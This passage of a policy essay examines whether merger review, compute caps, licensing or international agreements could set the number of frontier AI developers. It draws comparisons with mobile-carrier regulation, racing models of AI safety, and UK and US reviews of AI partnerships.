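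For a regulator reviewing a merger, the cross-country average is a reasonable starting point for estimating the effect on prices, but it can't replace estimates of how many customers switch between the two carriers, how much spare capacity their rivals have and whether the merged network would be faster. The average is less useful for setting the number of carriers in advance, because the best number depends on a country's size, terrain and available spectrum.

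The government controls how much spectrum is available for mobile service. Elliott and colleagues found that a little more spectrum is worth more to society than carriers are willing to pay for it, so auction prices may understate the benefit of moving frequencies from other uses to mobile service. More spectrum would raise speeds with any number of carriers, including four, so a government worried about slow networks could allocate more of it instead of approving a merger.

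## What a target number of frontier AI developers would be for, and what merger review could do

Mobile regulators mostly wanted more carriers, because they expected competition to lower prices. Writers disagree about whether more frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, would be better. Some want fewer, because companies in a race may neglect safety and because a government can watch three companies more easily than thirty. Others want more, because they fear the power that one or two companies would have if nobody else could build comparable AI.

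### The case for fewer developers and the case for more

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes the best recent argument for fewer developers. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely.

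Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the Harris School of Public Policy, told the school (2026) that above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing to build AGI even though their expected losses from it outweigh their expected gains. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Below that number, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

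Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps only in some settings, and that a cautious government project can also help, although it adds a developer. So even in their model, the effect of another developer depends partly on how it behaves.

The argument for more developers is that a few companies could otherwise gain too much power. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned in a January 2025 FTC press release that big technology companies' partnerships with AI developers could lock in customers and deprive start-ups of what they need to compete. The wider fear is that if AI came to do most paid work, the owners of the best systems could take much of the world's income, and governments could come to depend on those owners.

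A single developer might be careful about safety and still have too much power. It would be easier to inspect than ten developers, but inspectors would have no other developer to compare it with.

### How the racing model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early version of the argument for fewer developers. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

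A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing to that rival. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth safety × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

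safety = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each one is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

The table uses their formulas for the chance of disaster, with *e* set to 0.5. When *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the weakest possible capability to the strongest. When *μ* is 5, capability matters much more.

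| Teams | No capabilities known, *μ* = 1 | Each knows only its own, *μ* = 1 | All capabilities known, *μ* = 1 | Each knows only its own, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 1.3% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

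Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, but their model leaves out any change a merger might make to the teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are known, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* = 1 and three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the other two merge and reach a capability of 0.9, there is one team fewer, but the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

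By the same formula, a merger between the leader and its closest rival would reduce the danger. But competition authorities tend to be more willing to let two weaker firms merge to compete with a leader, as the UK did with Vodafone and Three.

### Is the number what matters?

The racing model has a serious weakness because each team chooses its safety once and never responds to what the others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and can stop at any time. A company wants to continue as long as the percentage increase in profit from another step is larger than the step's percentage risk of disaster. If a month of development would raise profit by 3 per cent, the company would continue at a 2 per cent risk but would want to stop at a 4 per cent risk, as long as its rival stopped too.

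If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk outweighs the gain. Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument extends to more than two companies, so having several developers need not lead to disaster. But having only two doesn't prevent disaster, because they may race forever if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, and they always will if they have too little trust in each other's rationality.

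The chance of a voluntary pause may also depend on timing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models two companies. When they are evenly matched, both pause if their AI is only a little more capable than is safe, but they race once it is far more capable than that.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives figures that allow a comparison between having fewer labs and coordinating the existing ones. Each lab divides its compute, or computing power, between customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

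*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *κ* measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

| | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
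|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario, not a measurement, so comparing the rows is more useful than any single number. In that scenario, going from three labs to two cuts the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule on research cuts it by 69.

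The comparison is probably still too favourable to mergers. Gan gives each lab the same amount of compute however many labs there are, so going from three labs to two also removes the third lab's chips. A merged company would keep those chips and could use them to move faster. Gan also assumes that adding labs doesn't increase the total danger at a given pace. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure to race peaks at three labs and then declines, but total risk keeps rising up to five labs.

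*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence, but it doesn't test the number of competitors. In the experiment, people played a race in pairs, and the paper analyses the choices of 338 of them. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was less robust. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference.

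This fits the idea that rivalry encourages people to cut corners. But a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

### Who counts as a frontier developer?

A regulator could count mobile carriers by checking who held spectrum licences and ran a network, but there is no such list for frontier AI developers. Gan's scenario has three labs, following a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

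Nvidia is mainly a chip company, which leaves five American developers. There may be just two or three if the definition includes only companies within a few months of the best model. A definition that allows a one-year lag would probably add several Chinese developers.

A legal definition can give yet another count of frontier developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and puts extra duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A fixed threshold will cover more companies as chips get cheaper, even if the number at the frontier stays the same.

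Ownership also complicates the count. Google competes with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, but has also invested in it. The old US spectrum cap treated a 20 per cent stake in a carrier as full ownership. A similar rule for AI could count some developers and their largest investors as one company.

### The limits of merger review

Merger review can block or allow takeovers that would reduce the number of developers. It can't stop a new company from entering, order two companies to combine or keep a failing one in business. It is therefore of some use to a government that wants to keep the developers it has, but of little use to one that wants fewer, because an authority can reduce the number only by approving mergers that companies propose.

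Even then, the number might rise again. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and people who leave a merged company could also start another. A new carrier needed spectrum that the government controlled, but a new AI developer can get the money, staff and chips it needs privately unless the government also limits compute.

### The British decisions on AI partnerships

The UK's CMA examined several deals between large technology companies and AI developers in 2024 and 2025. Before it could judge whether a deal harmed competition, it had to establish that the deal was a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* explains that the buyer must gain at least "material influence" over the other company's policy. The two higher levels are de facto control, which is the practical ability to decide that policy, and full legal control. The other company must also have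 enough UK turnover, or the two companies together must supply more than 25 per cent of a product or service.

| Deal | Decision | CMA's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | A merger, but unlikely to harm competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Did not qualify for review |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did not qualify for review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Did not qualify for review |

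Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and accepted that it had held material influence over the company since 2019. The CMA therefore investigated whether that influence had since become de facto control. The investigation began in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. The CMA thought Microsoft might have played an important part in his return.

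Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of compute, but in January 2025, while the CMA was investigating their partnership, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on most new capacity instead. The CMA gave this change particular weight when it concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but didn't control it. It added that this conclusion didn't mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

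TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected government pressure to favour growth, and that the decision came a day after the formal inquiry opened. The one-day inquiry is weak evidence of such pressure, because the CMA had already spent fifteen months on the case. The ladder of control is a more basic problem, because a company can gain influence over a small developer early and add to it gradually without taking a step large enough to trigger a review.

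Investors can also structure a deal to limit their formal control. Amazon could convert its $4 billion investment in Anthropic into non-voting shares in certain circumstances, according to Competition Intelligence's *CMA decides that Amazon/ Anthropic does not qualify for investigation* (2024). Amazon also got a long-term, non-exclusive licence to offer Anthropic's models in its own services.

The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Google's partnership with Anthropic failed two of the CMA's tests for merger review, because Google hadn't gained material influence and Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, the threshold at the time. Turnover is a poor measure of a frontier developer's importance, because a developer can raise billions and train a leading model before it earns much in any one country. In the US mobile market, the FCC had to consent to the transfer of a spectrum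 licence even if the seller had no revenue.

### Hiring a team instead of buying a company

In March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired staff from Inflection, an AI start-up. They included its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, its chief scientist and several top engineers, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*. Microsoft didn't buy the company, but the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, still treated the arrangement as a merger. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, this was because the core team had moved to Microsoft, which also got access to Inflection's intellectual property. Computer Weekly reported that the CMA also said acquiring a team with the right knowledge might count as a merger even without other assets.

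A hiring deal therefore doesn't automatically escape review in Britain. The Inflection deal passed because the company had little business in the UK, so the deal did little to reduce competition there. A regulator could, for the same reason, clear a deal involving a start-up that had hardly any customers but was one of the few teams able to train a frontier model. If the aim were to preserve the number of developers, the team's ability would matter more than its sales.

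Later deals took similar forms. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive. The following month Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its leaders. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in early 2026 was a full takeover, but SpaceX had no frontier models. None of these deals combined two frontier developers, so they are weak evidence of how an authority would treat a merger that did.

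### What the FTC found

In the United States, the FTC required companies to provide information for a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) put the publicly reported investments at $13.75 billion for Microsoft, $8 billion for Amazon and $2.55 billion for Google. The investors received significant equity and some rights to share revenue. Some also received exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions, and the agreements left open a full takeover.

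The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. If an investor puts in $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on those services, most of the money returns to the investor as revenue. The developer gets discounted compute but may find it expensive to switch to another supplier. The investor may also see the developer's finances, customer usage and technical plans, which could help it build competing models.

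Like an MVNO, the developer depends on a company that may compete with it. But the money and compute may also let a developer keep building frontier models when it otherwise couldn't afford to. The partnerships could therefore increase the number of developers while making each one less independent.

FTC staff said the report wasn't a formal legal or economic analysis and didn't judge whether anyone had broken the law. They listed three areas to watch: access to compute and engineers, switching costs, and the sharing of sensitive information. The study disclosed details that a merger review might have kept confidential, but it imposed no conditions on the companies.

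### Could an authority take safety into account?

The merger tests in the United States, Britain and the EU are about competition. As worded, they don't allow an authority to block a merger merely because it would make catastrophe more likely, or to approve one that harms competition because it would make catastrophe less likely. Safety could still matter as part of a product's quality. For example, if two developers compete to offer business customers more reliable models, a merger could give them less reason to improve reliability.

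Two developers might instead argue that merging would make them safer, because they could stop racing each other. They would probably struggle to meet the three conditions in the EU's draft guidelines. The benefit must be verifiable, and nobody can verify a fall in the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. It must also depend on the merger, which it wouldn't if the developers could agree on safety rules without merging. The condition that consumers share in the benefit is poorly suited to this case, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't the developers' customers.

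A government could use a wider test, such as the FCC's public-interest test or the British rules that let ministers intervene in mergers that affect national security. Either could probably cover some dangers from AI, but somebody would have to decide how much extra risk to accept for a given increase in competition.

Competition law could also discourage developers from cooperating on safety as an alternative to merging. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that regular standard-setting meetings between the accord's signatories may raise antitrust concerns. The Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition, which gives companies some room to cooperate. An agreement to slow research would be harder to defend than one on testing methods, because it would delay better products for customers.

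### A safety commitment as a merger remedy

In principle, a merger remedy has to address the harm the authority has found. The CMA cleared the merger of Vodafone and Three on condition that they build a better network, and more investment in a network could plausibly strengthen competition between carriers. An authority might consider clearing an AI merger on condition that the new company meet safety standards, but a promise to test models carefully wouldn't stop a merged developer from raising its prices. A safety condition would make more sense if the authority had found that the merger would weaken competition on safety, or if the law let it weigh safety separately.

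A merger condition on safety research would also be difficult to write. Inspectors can count a carrier's masts and check which frequencies they use. They could measure how much compute an AI developer uses for safety research, but they could not easily measure how much safer the research makes its models. As with carriers' investment promises, a developer might meet the target with work it would have done anyway, and the authority would find it hard to undo the merger if the condition failed.

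A merger remedy would also bind only the merged company. In Gan's three-lab example, if one lab cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas it would fall to 6 per cent if all three labs followed the rule.

Even a requirement on every lab might achieve less than expected. When Gan raises the share of compute that all three labs spend on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they also put more into capability research, at the expense of customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54 per cent. A commitment to slow down would avoid that problem, but it would be a strange condition for a competition authority to impose, because such authorities normally want companies to improve their products faster.

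## Whether caps on computing power could set the number of frontier AI developers

Merger review can't stop new companies from training frontier models, but controlling the chips they need might. Computing power (compute) is the closest thing AI developers have to spectrum. A government could in principle cap each company's share of compute, reserve some for newcomers or license the largest training runs. But compute differs from spectrum in ways that make the number of developers much harder to control.

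### How compute differs from spectrum

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large data centres are easy to detect, and officials can count chips and measure their speed. A chip's owner can also keep others from using it, whereas an algorithm is easy to copy. Few companies can make the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

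All of this makes compute easier to regulate than most things a developer needs, but it is still a poor match for spectrum.

| | Spectrum | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it? | Nobody; it exists naturally | Private chip companies |
| Is the total fixed? | Yes, until the state releases more for mobile use | No, it tripled in 2025 |
| Does the state allocate it? | Yes, through licences | No, companies buy or rent it |
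| Can regulators see who holds it? | Yes, from licence records | Partly; large data centres are visible, but not who is using them or for what |
| Do borders contain it? | Yes, a carrier needs a local licence and masts | No, a developer can rent chips abroad |

A government that wanted to allocate compute would first have to acquire it. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the best chips at market prices, then resell or lease them at a rate chosen to control the speed of AI progress. This would be expensive, since worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and chips lose value in storage. It would also give the officials in charge great power over AI. Governments could instead limit how many chips companies make, but new factories take years to build, so output might not recover for years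 after they lifted the limit.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The usual unit for comparing AI chips is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the total and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

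AI chips are often owned by one company and used by another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google rents out much of what it owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative estimates of use at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 per cent of the chips in operation. Anthropic used at least 1 million, and xAI used 600,000 to 700,000. The frontier labs inside Google and Meta together used perhaps 15 per cent. The five developers combined probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

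A cap of 25 per cent would therefore have affected none of these developers if it counted the compute a developer uses. If it counted the compute a developer owns, Google would have been at the limit and OpenAI would have held almost nothing. The cap would guarantee at least four holders of compute, but some of them could have no frontier model, such as cloud companies or firms that use AI to recommend videos.

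The cap might matter more later. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their share grows by about a third each year, reaching about 80 per cent within five years. If they began with 10 per cent each, both would reach a 25 per cent cap in a little over three years.

A regulator would also have to decide whether the cap covers compute that serves customers. If it does, the cap could force a developer with a popular product to turn customers away. If it covers only training, inspectors would need to know what each chip is doing, and a developer could switch chips from serving customers to training at short notice.

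### Why a cap can't keep the number low

Suppose there are 100 units of compute in total, no developer may hold more than 25, and each needs 20 to train a frontier model. If frontier developers use all the compute, there must be at least four of them and at most five. Then better algorithms triple efficiency, so the same model takes 6.7 units. The cap still requires at least four developers, but up to fifteen could now train the model.

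Changing the cap wouldn't bring the number back to five. With a cap of 10 units, it would take at least ten developers to hold all 100 units. A cap of 50 would let two developers hold everything, but fifteen could still share it. The maximum number of developers depends on how much compute a model needs, and researchers keep reducing that amount.

Efficiency could triple in about a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, so a tripling could take from 8 to 22 months. Their data ended in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so the current rate may be different.

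The compute used to train the leading models has also grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, although there is little public data after early 2025. The table applies fourfold annual growth to the example and assumes that the total supply of compute triples each year, as it did in 2025.

| Model | Total compute | Compute needed | Most developers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's frontier model | 100 | 20 | 5 |
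| The same model, with efficiency tripled | 100 | 6.7 | 15 |
| The same model, with total compute tripled too | 300 | 6.7 | 45 |
| Next year's frontier model | 300 | 80 | 3 |

Over a year, the number of developers that could match today's best model might rise from five to 45, while the number that could train the new best model fell from five to three. A government should focus on the 45 if it worries that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and on the three if it worries about the power of the leading companies.

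A 25 per cent cap would then allow each developer 75 units, less than the 80 it needs, so none could train next year's model on schedule. They might still train it by using fewer chips for longer or by improving their algorithms. The cap would then slow progress at the frontier instead of setting the number of developers there.

### What a fixed number of licences would add

Licences could set a maximum number of developers, which a cap can't. A government might issue five licences for training runs above a certain amount of compute and forbid everyone else from carrying out such runs. If it also had to approve any transfer of a licence, as the FCC does with spectrum, it could stop two holders from merging even if one had little revenue.

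The licences would restrict models of a given capability only until developers could train them with less computing than the threshold. Suppose a licence is required above 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law. If training efficiency triples every year for five years, an unlicensed developer could then get the same result with about 4 × 10²³ operations. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could do that in about twelve days, whereas 10²⁶ operations would take them eight years. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting smaller data centres, or accept that the licences restrict only the newest models.

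In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. He didn't propose a fixed number of licences. Licensing tends to favour established companies even when the number of licences is unlimited, because they can more easily afford the lawyers and safety tests. If the number were fixed, a better newcomer couldn't enter until a holder gave up or lost its licence. The holders would also have good reason to lobby against issuing more licences, since each would earn more with fewer rivals.

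A government could limit this problem by making licences expire after a few years and letting newcomers compete for them. But a developer that expected to lose its licence would have less reason to invest in safety research whose benefits were years away. The number of licences would also set only the maximum number of developers, and there could be fewer, since some licences might go unsold, as the fourth 3G licence did in both Belgium and Greece.

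### The AI Diffusion rule

The closest precedent for a compute cap is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a US export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The administration wanted to keep frontier AI away from China and to keep the training of frontier models in the United States and allied countries, not to set the number of developers.

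The rule put no limit on sales to 18 close allies and kept a near-ban on sales to China, Russia and about twenty other countries. All other countries faced quotas. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave these quotas as numbers of advanced GPUs, the type of chip most developers use.

| Buyer or location | Limit |
|---|---|
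| A country outside the close allies | 50,000 GPUs |
| The same country, if its government signed an agreement with the US | 100,000 GPUs |
| A company from such a country that met US security standards | 320,000 GPUs over two years |
| A company from the US or a close ally that met the standards | 7% of its AI compute in any one such country |

Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs didn't count towards a country's quota. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) adds that a trusted company from the United States or a close ally could place at most 25 per cent of its AI compute outside those countries, and that American companies in the scheme had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million GPUs could therefore have placed 250,000 outside the United States and its close allies, but would have had to spread them over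 at least four countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, set the limits for trusted foreign companies about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need. The limits were close to a cap designed to keep the number of frontier developers in those countries at zero. BIS would have had to raise them regularly to keep them only a year behind. The rule didn't limit what a company could buy and use within the United States, so it couldn't have changed the number of developers there in the same way.

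The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced models, but it exempted open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Closed models, whose weights are secret, were exempt if they were less powerful than the best open one, so more of them would have become exempt each time a better open model came out.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia and AMD had argued that the limits could push those countries towards Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports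 to foreign markets*.

The government didn't formally repeal the rule until November 2026, but it never enforced it, so we can't learn from it how a cap affects developers. The rule does show how much opposition a cap can provoke even when it doesn't limit the largest AI companies' domestic purchases. A cap meant to change the number of American developers would have to limit those purchases.

### Following chips across borders

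BIS has since adopted other limits on compute. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), it will consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China if a product's shipments there are no more than half of that product's shipments to American customers. Like the FCC's spectrum screen, this limit rises with supply.

The rule that replaced the Diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity wasn't in itself subject to export controls, because no chip changed hands, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip might therefore have rented one in Malaysia. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than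 a set amount of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

A domestic cap would need many of the same rules and checks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule adds together linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting chips between sites. Exporters must identify the data centre's customers and their owners. The rule exempts compute used only to recommend products or content, so someone must also check what the chips are used for. A spectrum cap needs none of this, because a carrier can't secretly use another country's airwaves to serve its customers at home.

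### Public compute as a set-aside

A government could help a new AI developer by giving it access to publicly funded compute, much as a set-aside gives a new carrier spectrum. Reserving 40 MHz leaves incumbents with 40 MHz less to buy, whereas a public data centre doesn't directly limit how much compute incumbents can have. It does add to demand for chips, which may raise prices for everyone while supply is tight.

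Existing public projects are far too small to support a frontier developer. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced chips, or roughly 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of that year. The European Commission announced plans in 2025 for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One would have equalled around 6 per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and that share will be much lower by the time it opens. These projects can still be very useful to universities and to companies that build smaller models.

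A public programme large enough for a new frontier developer would be expensive. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, a million H100s would cost $31 billion before buildings and electricity, though newer chips provide the same computing power for less. A million H100s would only have matched Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. A carrier can use reserved spectrum for decades, but if the compute needed at the frontier grows fourfold each year, a data centre that is just large enough today will have a quarter of what is needed a year later. The government would have to keep paying for more, or the developer would have to earn enough to take over the payments.

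A company with cheap public compute could also profit by renting it to an incumbent at the market price, much as some Canadian newcomers sold reserved spectrum to the carriers they were meant to challenge. The government would have to ban such deals and check how the company used the chips.

### Renting compute from a rival

A new developer that couldn't afford its own data centres would have to rent, possibly from a company with a competing model. Dish depended on T-Mobile in a similar way, and established carriers refused to host SpaceX. AI companies have been more willing to rent to rivals. Anthropic rents from Google, which also has a contract with OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year.

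Several things may explain this. A company with more chips than it can use loses money on the idle ones. Cloud providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave don't have leading models to protect, so a customer refused by Google or xAI might just go to one of them. And a data centre can serve a developer from almost anywhere, whereas SpaceX needed networks that covered American streets and buildings.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have unusually strong bargaining power as customers, because each has billions of dollars in revenue and several suppliers. An unknown developer created as a merger remedy would have much less. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in 2026 as demand grew faster than supply, and a supplier with its own lab would probably serve that lab first if it ran short of chips. An authority could require the merged company to supply a fixed amount of compute at a fixed price for several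 years, as the European Commission did with network capacity in Ireland and Germany. But if the compute needed at the frontier quadruples each year, a fixed amount would soon be inadequate, so the contract would have to let the new developer buy more.

Such a remedy should also help the newcomer become independent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in investing in their own compute. A new developer would need that option more than they do, because the company renting it compute, like the investors the FTC studied, might learn about its plans.

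### Proposals to stop or centralise frontier training

The most detailed proposal to cap training would leave no developers working at the frontier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods.

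The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require official approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new runs at the scale of existing models as well as the next generation. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group of chips would pose little threat to the ban at first.

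Scher and colleagues recognise that better algorithms would gradually weaken a cap on computing power, so they would also restrict research into those algorithms. That research is much harder to police than a data centre because it can take place in someone's head. They also accept that their plan would give up useful AI, risk exposing commercial and military secrets, and could help authoritarian governments in some ways. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid extinction. They don't favour licensing because regulators don't know how to make superintelligent AI safe either.

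Foreign developers are a serious problem for any limit that one country adopts alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, but that is around a million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If the United States licensed only three developers, the world might still have five or six, with a larger share of them in China.

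Open-weight models would be another way around a limit. A company without a licence could download a strong model and improve it with far less compute than it would need to train one from scratch. A government could forbid licensed developers from publishing their weights, but it couldn't forbid developers abroad from doing so or recall a model that people had already copied.

Governments could instead combine frontier training in a joint project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Sastry and colleagues discuss the idea without endorsing it. They suggest one project might be more efficient if each additional developer has to pay for its own expensive safety and security measures. Member countries could also agree to pause the work if any of them had serious concerns, and they might trust a project they ran together more than a private company.

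The drawback of a single joint project is that one failure could do more damage. If a spy stole its best model, there might be no comparable model to help defend against it, and if its researchers misunderstood a danger, no rival lab would be able to notice. Several labs can try different approaches to safety and share what works. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, centralisation could make it easier for an oppressive government to monopolise AI. A joint project would need rules to prevent any one member from taking control, and there is not yet wide agreement on them.
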